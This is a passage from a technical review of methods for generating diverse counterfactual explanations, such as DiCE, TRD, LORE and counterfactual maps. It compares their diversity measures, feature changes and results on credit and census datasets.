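This formula does not include the factual, so the determinant shares the weakness of other scores based on distance. In the loan example, with a typical spread of 10 for incomes and terms, the pair "earn 31" and "earn 51" scores 0.889, and the pair "shorten the loan" and "lengthen the loan" scores 0.918. With a spread of 5 for incomes, the income pair scores 0.960, which is higher than the loan-term pair, although both of its counterfactuals recommend earning more.

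The second term of the formula partly makes up for this because it does involve the factual. Under an l1 distance, the distance between two actions that change separate features is the sum of their lengths. If both actions raise the same feature, it is only the difference between their lengths. So when distance from the factual is penalized, changing separate features puts the actions farther apart for the same penalty. With a spread of 10, earning 11 more and shortening the loan by 12 months have lengths of 1.1 and 1.2 and are 2.3 apart. Earning 11 more and earning 31 more have lengths of 1.1 and 3.1 but are only 2.0 apart.

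This indirect pressure probably explains one of Mothilal and colleagues' results. They compared DiCE with the same search without the determinant, using 500 test records from each of four datasets. On three datasets, DiCE's counterfactuals differed from one another on more numeric features, although the determinant does not count how many features differ.

The same formula also rewards changes to features that the model ignores. Suppose the search has found the same counterfactual twice, and one copy then moves by r on such a feature. With two counterfactuals and the published weights, the penalty for distance grows by 0.25r and the reward for diversity grows by 1 − 1/(1 + r)². The net gain is largest at r = 1, where the penalty grows by 0.25 and the reward by 0.75. A different action would often score better still, but DiCE improves its counterfactuals by small steps from random starting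 points and may never reach one. Its later step of removing needless changes therefore does more than tidy the output.

The determinant is better at detecting duplicates than the average distance between counterfactuals. It is zero whenever two counterfactuals are identical, whereas the average can still be high if another counterfactual is far away. But the determinant also depends on the number of counterfactuals. If every pair is 2 apart, two counterfactuals score 0.889, three score 0.741 and five score 0.461.

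The determinant also barely changes with distance once counterfactuals are well apart. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* (Asael, Deutch and colleagues, 2026) altered sets of five counterfactuals from DiCE to remove unrealistic combinations of values. On the Adult census data, the average distance between counterfactuals fell by a quarter, from 21.7 to 16.1, while the determinant fell only from 0.976 to 0.959. On New York housing data, the distance fell by 45% and the determinant by 7%.

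In an example from the same study, three counterfactuals get a high score even though they all more than double the size of an apartment. A model predicts that a one-bedroom Manhattan apartment of 679 square feet is worth less than $1 million. The prediction would change if the apartment had 1,568 square feet and three bathrooms, 2,365 square feet and four bedrooms, or 3,075 square feet, four bedrooms and two bathrooms. These counterfactuals change three different sets of features, and their determinant is 0.88.

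### Taking the ten best solutions

A solver can also return several counterfactuals without any rule or reward for diversity. *Generating Likely Counterfactuals Using Sum-Product Networks* (Němeček, Pevný and Mareček, 2024) describes two such methods. Both extend the solver approach to neural networks and minimise the scaled l1 distance. MIO, named after mixed-integer optimisation, requires only a close, actionable record that gets the desired outcome from the model. LiCE (Likely Counterfactual Explanations) adds an estimate of how probable a record is. One version accepts only counterfactuals at least as probable as the median training record.

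The solver returns up to ten of the best solutions it finds within two minutes. Němeček and colleagues wanted a pool from which to pick the most likely counterfactual. They mention that adding constraints and solving again could produce diversity, but they chose not to do this. Their solutions are therefore a useful baseline, though any similarity among them should not be counted as a failure of the method.

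### Sampling approved records and summarising them

Sabu and colleagues published Tractable Recourse Distributions (TRD) in August 2026. Instead of searching for a few best records, TRD builds a probability distribution over favourable records for each person and draws from it. It works in five steps:

1. It learns how common each kind of record is among people in the training data who had a good outcome. This gives a distribution p⁺, stored as a probabilistic circuit, a network that builds a complex distribution by adding and multiplying simple ones.
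2. It tilts p⁺ towards records that resemble the factual.
3. It fixes the features that the person cannot change and limits one-way features to their possible direction.
4. It draws 10,000 records and discards those that the classifier refuses or that break a known causal rule, such as one linking more education to a higher age.
5. It sorts the remaining records into clusters and returns the most central record of each.

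The tilted distribution in the second step is

p̃(x′) ∝ p⁺(x′) · exp(−δ · l1(x, x′) − ν · l0(x, x′))

where x is the factual, δ sets the price of large changes and ν the price of each changed feature. For the Adult data, Sabu and colleagues chose δ = 0.6 and ν = 1. Each extra changed feature then multiplies a record's weight by e⁻¹, or 0.37, before any charge for the size of the change. In the loan example with a spread of 10, earning 51 lies 2.0 further from the factual than earning 31. If the two records were equally common among people with good outcomes, TRD would draw the higher income about 0.3 times as often.

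The penalty per feature discourages needless changes but does not eliminate them, because people who repaid their loans differ from the applicant in many ways and far more records contain some needless change than none. Strengthening the tilt helps only up to a point, because most of the probability then concentrates around the applicant's own refused record. When Sabu and colleagues raised δ from 0.6 to 4 on the Adult dataset, the average number of changed features fell from 4.07 to 2.12, but TRD found nothing usable for 42% of people.

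TRD has no term that rewards diversity, so its diversity comes from the variety of approved records. Sabu and colleagues checked that clustering did not create this diversity. Records picked at random from the pool already varied a good deal, and clustering mainly made the chosen ones more plausible.

The clustering step discards much of the variety that sampling finds. It chooses the number of clusters with the silhouette score, which compares how close each record is to its own cluster and to the next one. The number of clusters hardly changes as the pool grows. Sabu and colleagues varied the number of draws from 125 to 16,000 and counted how many of the pool's feature sets were shown to the person. As the draws increased, the share fell from 34% to 9% on Adult and from 22% to about 1% on German Credit. Grouping the pool by feature set would keep more of these sets, but many would differ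 only by unnecessary changes, which would have to be removed first.

### How the methods compare

Sabu and colleagues compared TRD with DiCE, LiCE and MIO on three datasets: Adult, German Credit and Give Me Some Credit, which concerns financial distress among borrowers. They took the classifiers, the rules about permitted changes and the five-fold data split from Němeček and colleagues. DiCE, LiCE and MIO could return at most ten counterfactuals per person, while the number for TRD was determined by the method itself. The diversity scores cover only counterfactuals that the model classified favorably and that followed the rules. "Served" is the share of people who received at least one of these.

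| Dataset | Method | Count-diversity | Distinct feature sets / number returned | Features changed | Served |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | DiCE | 0.62 | 5.80 / 6.40 | 4.79 | 59.8% |
| | LiCE | 0.00 | 1.00 / 10.00 | 3.22 | 89.1% |
| | MIO | 0.19 | 2.45 / 9.68 | 2.75 | 97.0% |
| | TRD | 0.27 | 2.52 / 4.09 | 4.08 | 100% |
| German Credit | DiCE | 0.39 | 5.00 / 5.00 | 6.00 | 0.6% |
| | LiCE | 0.01 | 1.18 / 10.00 | 1.52 | 99.1% |
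| | MIO | 0.12 | 7.72 / 10.00 | 2.60 | 99.1% |
| | TRD | 0.21 | 3.36 / 3.49 | 3.77 | 100% |
| Give Me Some Credit | DiCE | 0.51 | 4.75 / 6.38 | 6.08 | 100% |
| | LiCE | 0.00 | 1.00 / 10.00 | 4.12 | 100% |
| | MIO | 0.23 | 8.62 / 10.00 | 2.98 | 100% |
| | TRD | 0.44 | 1.83 / 2.67 | 5.81 | 100% |

LiCE's ten counterfactuals are almost the same record. Their count-diversity is 0.00, which means that they hardly differ even in amounts. The likelihood calculation may be the cause, because it adds switches to the program that are not part of the record. The solver may be counting one record with different switch settings as several solutions. MIO has no likelihood calculation, and its ten solutions did differ.

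On Give Me Some Credit, the two diversity measures rank TRD and MIO in opposite orders. TRD has nearly twice MIO's count-diversity (0.44 to 0.23) but fewer than two distinct feature sets, compared with 8.62 for MIO. Most of TRD's lead in count-diversity comes from changing more features, which leaves more room for counterfactuals to differ. TRD changed 1.95 times as many features as MIO, close to the 1.91 ratio between their scores. When count-diversity is divided by the number of features changed, the two methods are about level on Give Me Some Credit and Adult, while TRD keeps a modest lead on German Credit.

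MIO's high count of feature sets is no more reliable as a sign of different advice. Give Me Some Credit has about ten features, so a count-diversity of 0.23 means that a typical pair of MIO's counterfactuals differed on a little over two of them. Each counterfactual changed about three features, so a pair with no changes in common would have differed on about six. A typical pair must therefore have shared about two of its three changed features, mostly with the same new values. That looks more like one core action with a varying extra than nine separate strategies. TRD's counterfactuals, by contrast, each changed nearly six features, usually the same ones, but gave them different values. Some of these differences may be real trade-offs and others only larger versions of the same change, and neither measure can separate the two.

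MIO's lists on German Credit show another sign of padding. The most plausible counterfactual in each list changed 1.91 features on average, at a distance of 2.68, while the average over the whole list was 2.60 features, at a distance of 2.70. The extra changes were tiny, which is consistent with the solver filling its list with slight variations on the best solution. Sabu and colleagues did not report removing needless changes before counting feature sets, so such changes may account for part of MIO's count of 7.72.

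### How much the number returned matters

MIO returned up to ten counterfactuals, so it could reach ten distinct feature sets for each person, while TRD sets its list length itself, which kept its average to 4.09 or less. Dividing the number of distinct feature sets by the number of counterfactuals returned seems fairer and changes some of the rankings. On German Credit, 96% of TRD's counterfactuals added a new feature set, compared with 77% of MIO's, and on Adult, 62% did, compared with 25%. But this measure favours short lists, since a list of one always scores 100%.

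It would be better to compare lists of equal length, which the published averages allow us to do roughly. On Give Me Some Credit, three counterfactuals picked at random from MIO's ten would nearly always have three different feature sets, so list length does not explain why TRD averages only 1.83 feature sets there. On German Credit, if MIO's list were cut to TRD's length, the two methods would have about the same number of feature sets. On Adult, TRD would have more, because MIO found only 2.45 feature sets even with nearly ten counterfactuals.

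Count-diversity has no such ceiling, because it averages over pairs, but list length can still affect it. A method that returns three counterfactuals can choose ones that lie far apart, but a method that returns ten has to include some that are closer together. Mothilal and colleagues avoid this problem by requesting the same number from each method. In their tests, requesting more counterfactuals also revealed a weakness in searches that merely start from several random points. When asked for ten on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending with only one numeric feature, such a search returned mostly duplicates or invalid counterfactuals.

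### Diverse sets that people cannot use

DiCE has the highest count-diversity on all three datasets, and on German Credit each counterfactual in the table changes a different set of features. But only 0.4% of its outputs on German Credit were actionable, all for one applicant, so its diversity scores there describe only that applicant's counterfactuals. In a separate test with 500 records per dataset, Němeček and colleagues had also found a low rate on German Credit, where DiCE gave an actionable counterfactual in 3.4% of cases, compared with 65.4% on Adult and 100% on Give Me Some Credit.

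The number of changes helps to explain the failures. In Němeček and colleagues' test, DiCE's valid counterfactuals for German Credit changed 8.7 features on average, so probably few of them could avoid every fixed feature. The setup may also have contributed. Mothilal and colleagues let the user specify which features may change and within what range, and Asael and colleagues ran DiCE with some features held fixed. The 0.4% therefore shows what happens when the search for diversity can change features that should have been fixed, and it is weak evidence that DiCE must behave this way.

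TRD found counterfactuals for everyone and also did well on plausibility. Its counterfactuals were on average the most probable on German Credit and Give Me Some Credit, while LiCE's were more probable on Adult. But Sabu and colleagues measured plausibility with the same learned distribution that TRD samples from, which gives TRD an advantage.

### Evidence from other tests

RecourseBench, the collection of 27 methods, includes a smaller comparison of diverse sets. Ahmed and colleagues used four methods to generate up to five counterfactuals per person on German Credit. The methods were DiCE; EMC-COLS, which looks for a set likely to satisfy a user whose costs are unknown; Diverse Dist., which chooses among existing records; and CEMSP, which looks for minimal sufficient changes. The results below are for a neural network and use l2 distances. The last column divides the distance between counterfactuals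 by their distance from the factual.

| Method | Valid | Distance between counterfactuals | Distance from factual | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE | 100% | 1.07 | 1.10 | 0.97 |
| CEMSP | 74% | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| EMC-COLS | 98% | 0.88 | 0.80 | 1.11 |
| Diverse Dist. | 100% | 0.26 | 0.23 | 1.16 |

DiCE ranks first on distance between counterfactuals and Diverse Dist. ranks last by a wide margin, but their order is reversed on the ratio. Diverse Dist.'s counterfactuals stay close to the factual, so they can't be very far from one another. DiCE's are farther apart but make much larger changes, just as TRD's higher count-diversity came with a larger number of changes.

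The ratio can also show whether actions change the same features. By Pythagoras' theorem, two actions of equal length that change none of the same features are 1.41 times that length apart, and unequal lengths only raise the ratio. DiCE, EMC-COLS and Diverse Dist., which returned almost no invalid counterfactuals, have ratios well below 1.41, so many of the counterfactuals in their sets must change some of the same features.

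The closest Ahmed and colleagues came to counting feature sets was measuring the share of valid counterfactuals that are unique. All four methods scored 100%, which rules out exact copies but not near-copies. They also tried to reproduce DiCE's original claims, and confirmed on COMPAS that DiCE gives more diverse sets of counterfactuals than versions without the determinant. They list the claims as only partly verified because they had no exact published figures to compare with their own.

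Asael and colleagues tested whether DiCE's varied records could exist. They used denial constraints, rules that forbid certain combinations of values. One forbids a doctorate for anyone under 17. Others compare two records. For example, an apartment with more bedrooms and more bathrooms than another of the same type can't have less floor space. They wrote some rules by hand and extracted others automatically from the data. Every DiCE counterfactual broke at least one rule on Adult and on a synthetic tax dataset, as did 97.1% on New York housing and 55.9% on a larger census dataset.

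These percentages depend on how strict the rules are. A rule extracted from existing records may forbid a combination that is merely rare, and a counterfactual fails if it breaks even one rule. Still, the results are a reason not to treat statistical plausibility as proof that a record is possible. On Adult, Asael and colleagues also tested two methods that, like TRD, learn the distribution of the data. Every well-formed counterfactual from these two methods broke at least one rule. They did not test TRD itself.

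They repair DiCE's output by moving each counterfactual to the nearest record that satisfies every rule. If the model rejects the repaired record, they run DiCE again from there. On the housing data, repairs tended to move different counterfactuals towards the same few permitted records, and the determinant fell from 0.979 to 0.714. They therefore required each repaired record to differ from every earlier one on at least two changeable features, by more than the feature's median absolute deviation, which raised the determinant to 0.913. In the loan example, this requirement would exclude "earn 51" if "earn 31" were already in the set. It would also exclude the longer loan if the shorter one were, because the two records differ only in the term.

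## Counterfactuals from different leaves of a decision tree

A decision tree puts the shorter loan and the longer loan in different leaves, so a method that takes one counterfactual from each favourable leaf keeps both. Laugel and colleagues argue that counterfactuals in different leaves follow different paths from the root and "as a consequence rely on different actions". But a path is a list of conditions on a record, and an applicant may already meet many of them, so two different paths could still require the same action.

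### Why a leaf gives at most one direction pattern

Suppose all features are numeric and each test in the tree compares one feature with a threshold. The tests on the path to a leaf then restrict each feature to an interval, possibly with no limit on one side. A leaf is therefore a box containing every record whose features all lie in their intervals. For example, leaf B of the loan tree contains the records with an income of at most 30, a term above 12 and at most 36, and savings above 5.

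For an applicant outside the box, there are three possibilities for each feature:

- The applicant's value lies below the interval. Every record in the box has a higher value, so the applicant must raise it.
- The value lies above the interval, so the applicant must lower it.
- The value lies inside the interval, so the applicant can leave it alone.

If a counterfactual in the box changes a feature that was already inside its interval, that change is needless, because undoing it leaves the record in the box with the same favourable decision. A counterfactual without needless changes therefore raises the features that lie below their intervals, lowers those that lie above, and leaves the rest unchanged. All such counterfactuals in one leaf have the same direction pattern, however far into the box they go.

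Some leaves give no pattern, because every record in them includes a change the applicant doesn't need. Suppose the bank's tree split leaf E, for incomes above 50, into one leaf with savings of at most 5 and another with savings above 5, and approved both. The applicant, who has an income of 20 and savings of 1, would have to raise both features to reach the leaf with higher savings. But raising income alone would put the applicant in the other leaf, where the bank also approves.

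So each favourable leaf gives at most one direction pattern. Laugel and colleagues point out that the number of leaves limits how many counterfactuals a leaf-based method can return. The limit on actions with different patterns can be even lower.

### Different leaves with the same advice

Counterfactuals from different leaves can require changes in the same direction. In the loan tree, a test that compares income with 50 separates leaves D and E, but the applicant's income is below both intervals, so the applicant needs only a higher income to reach either leaf. The five favourable leaves therefore give four direction patterns. Choosing records from different leaves guarantees only that they differ in at least one value, because the leaves' boxes never overlap.

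Two leaves with a shared pattern can still offer a real choice of amounts. Suppose another lender's tree approves applicants with incomes above 30 and up to 50 if their savings are above 10, and applicants with incomes above 50 if their savings are above 5. The same applicant could then be approved by earning 11 more and saving 10 more, or by earning 31 more and saving 5 more.

This suggests a simple way to clean a list that contains the nearest record from every favourable leaf, which is to drop any action if another on the list changes no feature by more and none in the opposite direction. The rule drops E and keeps both mixtures of income and savings. It also removes every action with a needless change, because undoing that change gives an approved record in another favourable leaf, and the nearest record in that leaf requires no larger change on any feature. For the same reason, it removes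 actions with needless changes that can be undone only together, without searching every subset of the changes. A tree with 50 favourable leaves requires 1,225 pairwise comparisons.

### Searching every leaf

*Counterfactual Explanations for Oblique Decision Trees* (Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada, 2021) proves that searching the favourable leaves one at a time finds the exact nearest counterfactual. When each test uses a single numeric feature, a feature's new value is the median of its current value and the two ends of the leaf's interval for that feature. Leaf D's income interval runs from 31 to 50, in whole thousands, so an applicant who earns 20 would move to 31, the median of 20, 31 and 50. An applicant who already earned 40 would stay at 40.

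A leaf's nearest record is the same under any distance that adds up a separate term for each feature, as long as a larger change never makes a term smaller. The choice among these distances therefore affects the order of the list but not which record each leaf contributes.

Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada also state that the l1 distance, the squared l2 distance and any mixture of them lead to the same solution in such trees. This is true within a leaf, but the choice between leaves can depend on the distance. If one leaf requires a change of 6 in income and another requires changes of 4 in both savings and debt, the first leaf is closer under the l1 distance (6 versus 8), while the second is closer under the squared l2 distance (32 versus 36).

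To give people a choice, they suggest returning the solutions from all favourable leaves in order of cost. They expect the leaves to lie far apart, so that "their solutions will markedly differ in character". D and E are a counterexample because they share a border at an income of 50. A tree's leaves cover the whole space of records, so every leaf touches others, and favourable leaves often touch each other. Their experiments compare distances and running times, which can't show how often the expectation holds.

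The first record on such a list never contains a needless change, because undoing the change would give a nearer approved record. The records below it may contain needless changes, so the list still needs cleaning.

### Leaves that contain several actions

The limit of one pattern per leaf holds only for numeric features. If a test separates holiday loans from all other loans, an applicant who asked for a holiday loan could reach the same leaf by borrowing for a car or for a training course. If each new category counts as its own pattern, that leaf contains several, and a method that takes one counterfactual from it returns only one of them. For trees with single-feature tests, Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada try each category in turn and keep the best. Listing the others would take almost no extra work, since the search has already compared them.

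Some trees give each category its own branch, which avoids the problem unless a category is itself a mixture, such as "other job".

The limit also fails for oblique trees, whose tests compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold. Suppose a leaf contains everyone whose income minus debt is at least 10, and the applicant has an income of 24 and a debt of 20. The applicant needs to widen the gap from 4 to 10:

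| Action | Income | Debt | l1 | l2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earn more | 30 | 20 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Repay debt | 24 | 14 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Do some of each | 27 | 17 | 6 | 4.2 |

All three records lie in the same leaf and none contains a needless change, yet each has a different direction pattern. A search with l2 distance returns the mixture. With l1 distance the three tie, and the result depends on how the solver breaks ties. Oblique trees also tend to have far fewer leaves than ordinary ones, so taking one record per leaf gives a shorter list and leaves out more of the options within each leaf.

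Another way to get alternatives from an oblique tree is to fix some features and search again, as Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada do in one example. Their tree predicts whether a person in the Adult census data earns at least $50,000. The factual instance is a 25-year-old man who left school after the 11th grade and works 40 hours a week as a machine operator.

| Features held fixed | Changes in the nearest counterfactual |
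|---|---|
| None | Race; native country; capital loss from 0 to 1 |
| Race, sex, native country | Vocational degree; marriage to a member of the armed forces; 39 hours a week |
| The same, plus education, marital status and relationship | Federal employer; job in the armed forces; capital gain from 0 to 1; capital loss from 0 to 3 |

The last two counterfactuals change different features, so the man gets two different suggestions. But the search offered the second only after he had rejected features used in the first. The results also show a weakness of using oblique tests to give advice. Cutting one hour from the working week looks like noise, but if the solution is exact, the decision depends on it.

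### How LORE builds a tree around one person

Many lenders use models that are not decision trees, so a leaf-based method must first build a tree that imitates the model. Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, do this separately for each person. Their method, LORE, needs only to query the original model, and works as follows:

1. It generates about 1,000 records that resemble the factual, using a genetic algorithm. The algorithm starts with copies of the factual and runs for ten generations. In each generation it selects the fittest records, swaps feature values between some of them, and replaces other values at random. One run rewards similar records that get the same decision as the factual, and another rewards similar records that get the opposite decision.
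2. It trains a small decision tree on these records, with the original model's decisions as labels. This is the surrogate tree.
3. It finds every path that leads to the opposite decision and counts how many of its conditions the factual breaks.
4. It keeps the paths with the lowest count, including ties, and discards the rest.
5. It turns each remaining path into a counterfactual by moving the features that break a condition just past the nearest limit.

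Guidotti and colleagues work through an example with a clerk aged 22 who has an income of 800 and has failed to get a loan. The surrogate tree contains four paths to approval:

| Path | Conditions | Conditions the clerk breaks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Age at most 25; clerk; income above 900 | Income | Kept |
| 2 | Age above 17 and at most 25; other job | Job | Kept |
| 3 | Age above 25; income at most 1,500; other job | Age, job | Dropped |
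| 4 | Age above 25; income above 1,500 | Age, income | Dropped |

The clerk gets two suggestions that involve different actions, earning a little over 900 or changing jobs. The paths that LORE dropped would add nothing useful, because they include a needless change in age. Path 3 requires the clerk to change jobs and wait to turn 26, but changing jobs is enough at 22. Path 4 also requires waiting, but a 22-year-old clerk with an income above 1,500 already meets the conditions of path 1.

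### What the rule of fewest changes loses

The example makes the rule look better than it is. In the second bank's small tree, the applicant could get approved by earning 6 more, or by saving 2 more and owing 2 less. Neither option includes an unnecessary change. LORE would count one broken condition for the first option and two for the second, so it would keep only the first. An applicant on a fixed salary would lose the only option they could use, even though it is the smaller change under both l1 and l2.

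The count is in effect the l0 distance from the factual to the leaf, so LORE prioritizes sparsity over everything else. In a test on German Credit, its counterfactual rules broke 1.8 conditions on average. The cut-off therefore tends to fall at one or two features, and LORE discards any longer plan, even if its steps are easy.

The count also includes changes a person cannot make. Guidotti and colleagues give an example from COMPAS in which the model rates a defendant as high risk. One counterfactual rule requires an age above 40, and the other requires the defendant to be Native American. If the tree had also contained a path with two changes within the defendant's control, LORE would have discarded it because each of these rules requires only one change. Guidotti and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people cannot lower their age or change their race, and suggest extending the measure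 to account for this. One way would be to rule out impossible paths before counting. Dropping only the dominated actions, instead of all the longer ones, would keep the remaining choices.

### How often the surrogate was right

A counterfactual from a surrogate tree is useful only if the original model gives it the same prediction as the tree. Guidotti and colleagues tested this on the Adult, COMPAS and German Credit datasets, with support vector machines, random forests and neural networks as the original models. The averages below measure how closely the tree's predictions matched the original model's, with 1 as a perfect match.

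| Records on which the tree and the model had to agree | Score |
|---|---|
| The generated records that trained the tree | 0.993 |
| The factual | 0.962 |
| Records that satisfy the counterfactual rules | 0.756 |
| The counterfactual itself | 0.588 |

The original model thus disagreed with the tree on about four in ten counterfactuals. Four simpler ways of generating the training records scored worse on the same measure, from 0.349 to 0.501. The score of 0.993 comes from records that the tree had already seen, so it is less reassuring than it looks. The drop from 0.993 is probably due in large part to LORE placing each counterfactual just past a threshold, where a small error in the threshold is enough to lose the approval.

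These results are for the 2018 version of LORE. They matter for diversity because a person given suggestions from two leaves may find that only one works. A method can check each counterfactual with a single query to the original model, and move it further into the box if it doesn't change the model's decision. The method also needs to check for needless changes against the original model, because the argument about boxes applies to the surrogate tree, and the original model may approve the same person with fewer changes.

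### A tree that halves every feature

Laugel and colleagues group LORE with a second method as ones that use decision trees to obtain different actions. The second, *A Step towards Global Counterfactual Explanations* (Becker, Burkart and colleagues, 2021), builds a tree by cutting the range of every feature in half, regardless of what the model does there. With D features, each division creates 2ᴰ smaller boxes. This is not a decision tree in the usual sense, because training a decision tree places the tests where the decisions change.

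The method then draws random records from each box, ten in the reported tests, and queries the model for their labels. If the labels all agree, the box gets that label. Otherwise, the method divides the box again, up to a maximum depth. To find a counterfactual, it starts from the box containing the factual and works outwards through neighbouring boxes until it meets one with a different label. To find several, it continues to the next-nearest boxes. Becker and colleagues state that using several boxes gives more diverse explanations.

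Different boxes may add no new advice. Suppose a bank approves anyone with an income of at least 50 and ignores savings. Incomes range from 0 to 100 and savings from 0 to 20. A learned tree would need only one test, on income, and have one favourable leaf. The halving method produces two favourable boxes, one with savings below 10 and one with savings above 10, and treats them as two sources of advice.

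The way the method picks a record from a box makes the problem worse. It takes one of the random records and searches the straight line between it and the factual for the point nearest the factual that the model still approves. Moving along a line changes all the features in proportion. For an applicant with an income of 40 and savings of 8, suppose the two random records are (70, 2) and (80, 16), with income first. The line searches end at (50, 6) and (50, 10). The applicant would read that they could earn 10 more and save 2 less, or earn 10 more and save 2 more. Both plans amount to earning 10 more, but they look like opposites, and even counting direction patterns gives two.

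The random labels can also hide options. If the model would approve a tenth of the records in a box, there is a 35% chance that it refuses all ten sampled records. The method then labels the whole box as unfavourable and never divides it.

Becker and colleagues report that their method becomes impractical at around 12 to 15 features. With the 14 features of the Adult data, one division creates 16,384 boxes. Preparing a tree of depth 2 took 1,001 seconds, and a tree of depth 3 took more than an hour. Coarse boxes also give distant counterfactuals. On Adult, the average distance from the factual was 2.19, compared with 0.59 for Wachter and colleagues' search. Once the tree is built, generating counterfactuals takes about 4 milliseconds on Adult.

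### Merging leaves into larger rules

A different use of surrogate trees removes some of the repetition between leaves. In *Counterfactual Metarules for Local and Global Recourse*, Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues (2024) train one surrogate tree for a whole dataset. Their method, T-CREx, considers the boxes of internal nodes as well as leaves, so a tree with 37 leaves has 73 candidate boxes. It keeps a box as a rule if the box contains at least a minimum share of realistic records and the original model gives the wanted decision to a high enough proportion of them. It then discards any rule that lies inside a larger one.

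In the loan example, this can merge D and E. If the tree compares income with 30 first and then with 50, the internal node for incomes above 30 contains both leaves. The bank approves everyone in that node, so T-CREx replaces the two leaves with one rule, "income above 30". If the tree compares income with 50 first, no node contains only D and E, so they remain separate. Whether they merge therefore depends on the order of the tests, which has nothing to do with the advice. Comparing the actions directly avoids this problem.

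T-CREx gives each person only the rule that requires the fewest changed features, and breaks ties in favour of the rule that covers more people. Like LORE, it favours sparsity, but it is even stricter about ties. Bewley and colleagues present a rule as a summary of many possible counterfactuals, because it gives a range of values for each feature. For numeric features, though, all the counterfactuals in that range have the same direction pattern for a given person once needless changes are removed, so the range offers only a choice of amounts.

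The same rule can require different actions from different people, as an example in the T-CREx paper shows. On a dataset about diabetes, one rule for a prediction of "no diabetes" requires a glucose level of at most 139.5 and an age of at most 30.5. It was the best rule for 12 people in a test sample. The five who were 30 or younger needed to lower their glucose by between 7.5 and 41.5. The other seven needed to be younger, though six of them already had low enough glucose. The direction pattern therefore depends on both the person and the box, so a lender can't label its favourable leaves with fixed advice. The example also shows that T-CREx lacks constraints on what people can change, which Bewley and colleagues list as a limitation.

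In a comparison with LORE and two other rule-based methods on nine datasets, T-CREx gave the most accurate rules on eight when 99% of the records in a rule had to get the wanted decision. With a threshold of 90%, its rules covered more people, but up to one in ten of the training records in a rule could be refusals, so a person who only just satisfies such a rule has no guarantee of approval.

### One counterfactual from each region

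A method can also divide the space into regions without a tree and take one counterfactual from each. *DCFO* (Amico, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to outlier detection, where a counterfactual shows how an unusual record would have to change to look normal. It explains the Local Outlier Factor, a score that compares the crowding around a record with the crowding around its nearest neighbours. A score near 1 is normal, and a common threshold for outliers is 1.5.

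The score is hard to search because it can jump when a small move gives a record a new neighbour. Amico and colleagues define a region as the set of positions where a record has the same nearest neighbours and those neighbours also keep the same nearest neighbours. Within a region the score changes smoothly, so an ordinary optimiser can look for the nearest normal position. To get several counterfactuals, DCFO accepts at most one from each region, "ensuring diversity by construction".

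This construction ensures only that the lists of neighbours differ. With 10 to 20 neighbours, each with as many neighbours of its own, a slight move can replace one neighbour on one list and start a new region. Two counterfactuals on either side of the border would then recommend nearly the same change. The regions also aren't boxes, so the argument that links leaves to direction patterns doesn't apply. DCFO also minimises l2 distance, so its counterfactuals may all change the same large set of features by different amounts.

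In tests on 50 datasets, DCFO ranked above Baycon and EACE for diversity. Amico and colleagues measured diversity with the determinant from DiCE, so the ranking doesn't show whether the counterfactuals change different features. They also gave a method a score of zero if it failed to produce several counterfactuals. DCFO found a valid counterfactual for every outlier, while Baycon found one for 84% of outliers on average and EACE for 38%, so part of DCFO's lead probably comes from failing less often.

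### Tree ensembles and millions of boxes

Lenders and hospitals often prefer tree ensembles, such as random forests, to single trees. An ensemble combines the outputs of many trees, each with its own boxes. Where one box from each tree overlaps with the others, every tree's output is constant, so the combined decision is too. If each test uses a single feature, these overlaps are also boxes, and each favourable one still gives at most one direction pattern for numeric features.

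Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2026), in *Counterfactual Maps*, use this to find exact nearest counterfactuals quickly. Their method converts the ensemble into an equivalent set of labelled boxes and stores them in a search index that groups nearby boxes. For each person, it can skip any group that must be further away than the best box found so far. It returns the nearest record in the nearest favourable box.

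A large forest has too many boxes to take one counterfactual from each. For a forest of 100 trees on a diabetes dataset with eight numeric features, the index had 4.54 million nodes, which implies more than two million boxes. Eight features allow only 6,560 direction patterns, so even if just half the boxes were favourable, there would be an average of about 170 per pattern. The ten nearest boxes could easily contain ten versions of the same action. Taking counterfactuals from different leaves is a rough way to get different actions in a small tree, but it hardly helps in a large forest.

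Showing only the nearest counterfactual also hides real alternatives. Khouna and colleagues report results from several methods for one record in a breast-cancer dataset, whose features are cell measurements on a scale from 1 to 10. No patient could act on these measurements, but the results show how close the alternatives can be. The methods include OCEAN, an older exact method that uses a solver, and EECE, which is faster but not guaranteed to find the nearest counterfactual.

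| Method | Changes that alter the prediction | Total change |
|---|---|---|
| OCEAN | Uniformity of size +2; uniformity of shape +1; cell size +1; bare nuclei +2; normal nucleoli +2 | 8 |
| Counterfactual maps | Uniformity of size +2; uniformity of shape +3; cell size +1; bare nuclei +2 | 8 |
| EECE | Uniformity of shape +3; bare nuclei +6 | 9 |

The two exact methods tie at the smallest possible total but change different sets of features. EECE's total is only one unit larger, and it changes two features instead of four or five. Many loan applicants would prefer this shorter list, which a search for only the nearest record would not return.

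Counterfactual maps return one result per search, and Khouna and colleagues leave sets of near-optimal alternatives to future work. Their index would suit that purpose well because it accepts a new cost function for each search, including prohibitively large penalties for certain changes, without being rebuilt. If the first result is an increase in income, a lender could forbid such increases and search again. This would give an action with a different direction pattern, rather than another box with the same pattern. Further searches are fast. On the breast-cancer data, 1,000 searches took 45 seconds, compared with 1,143 seconds for OCEAN.

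Preparing the boxes is the slow part, and took over 9 minutes on the same data. Khouna and colleagues therefore tested a version that stops after a million boxes and keeps track of the parts of the space it has not divided. It cut preparation time by up to 97% and could still prove that every counterfactual in the tests was the nearest one. That proof would not cover a full list of alternatives, because a more distant action with a different pattern could lie in an undivided part.

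## Moving the same feature in opposite directions

If a lender forbids changing a feature in one direction and searches again, the next action may change it in the other direction. This can happen with the term in the loan tree, since leaf A requires a shorter loan and leaf C a longer one. With many other models, the same applicant can never receive both recommendations. These models may approve some records with a higher value of the feature and some with a lower one, but in one of the two groups, changing the feature is always unnecessary.

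### Why a linear model rules it out

Suppose feature j of a linear classifier has a positive weight wⱼ, and an approved counterfactual x′ lowers that feature from xⱼ to x′ⱼ. Setting the feature back to its old value changes the weighted total, or score, by

wⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ)

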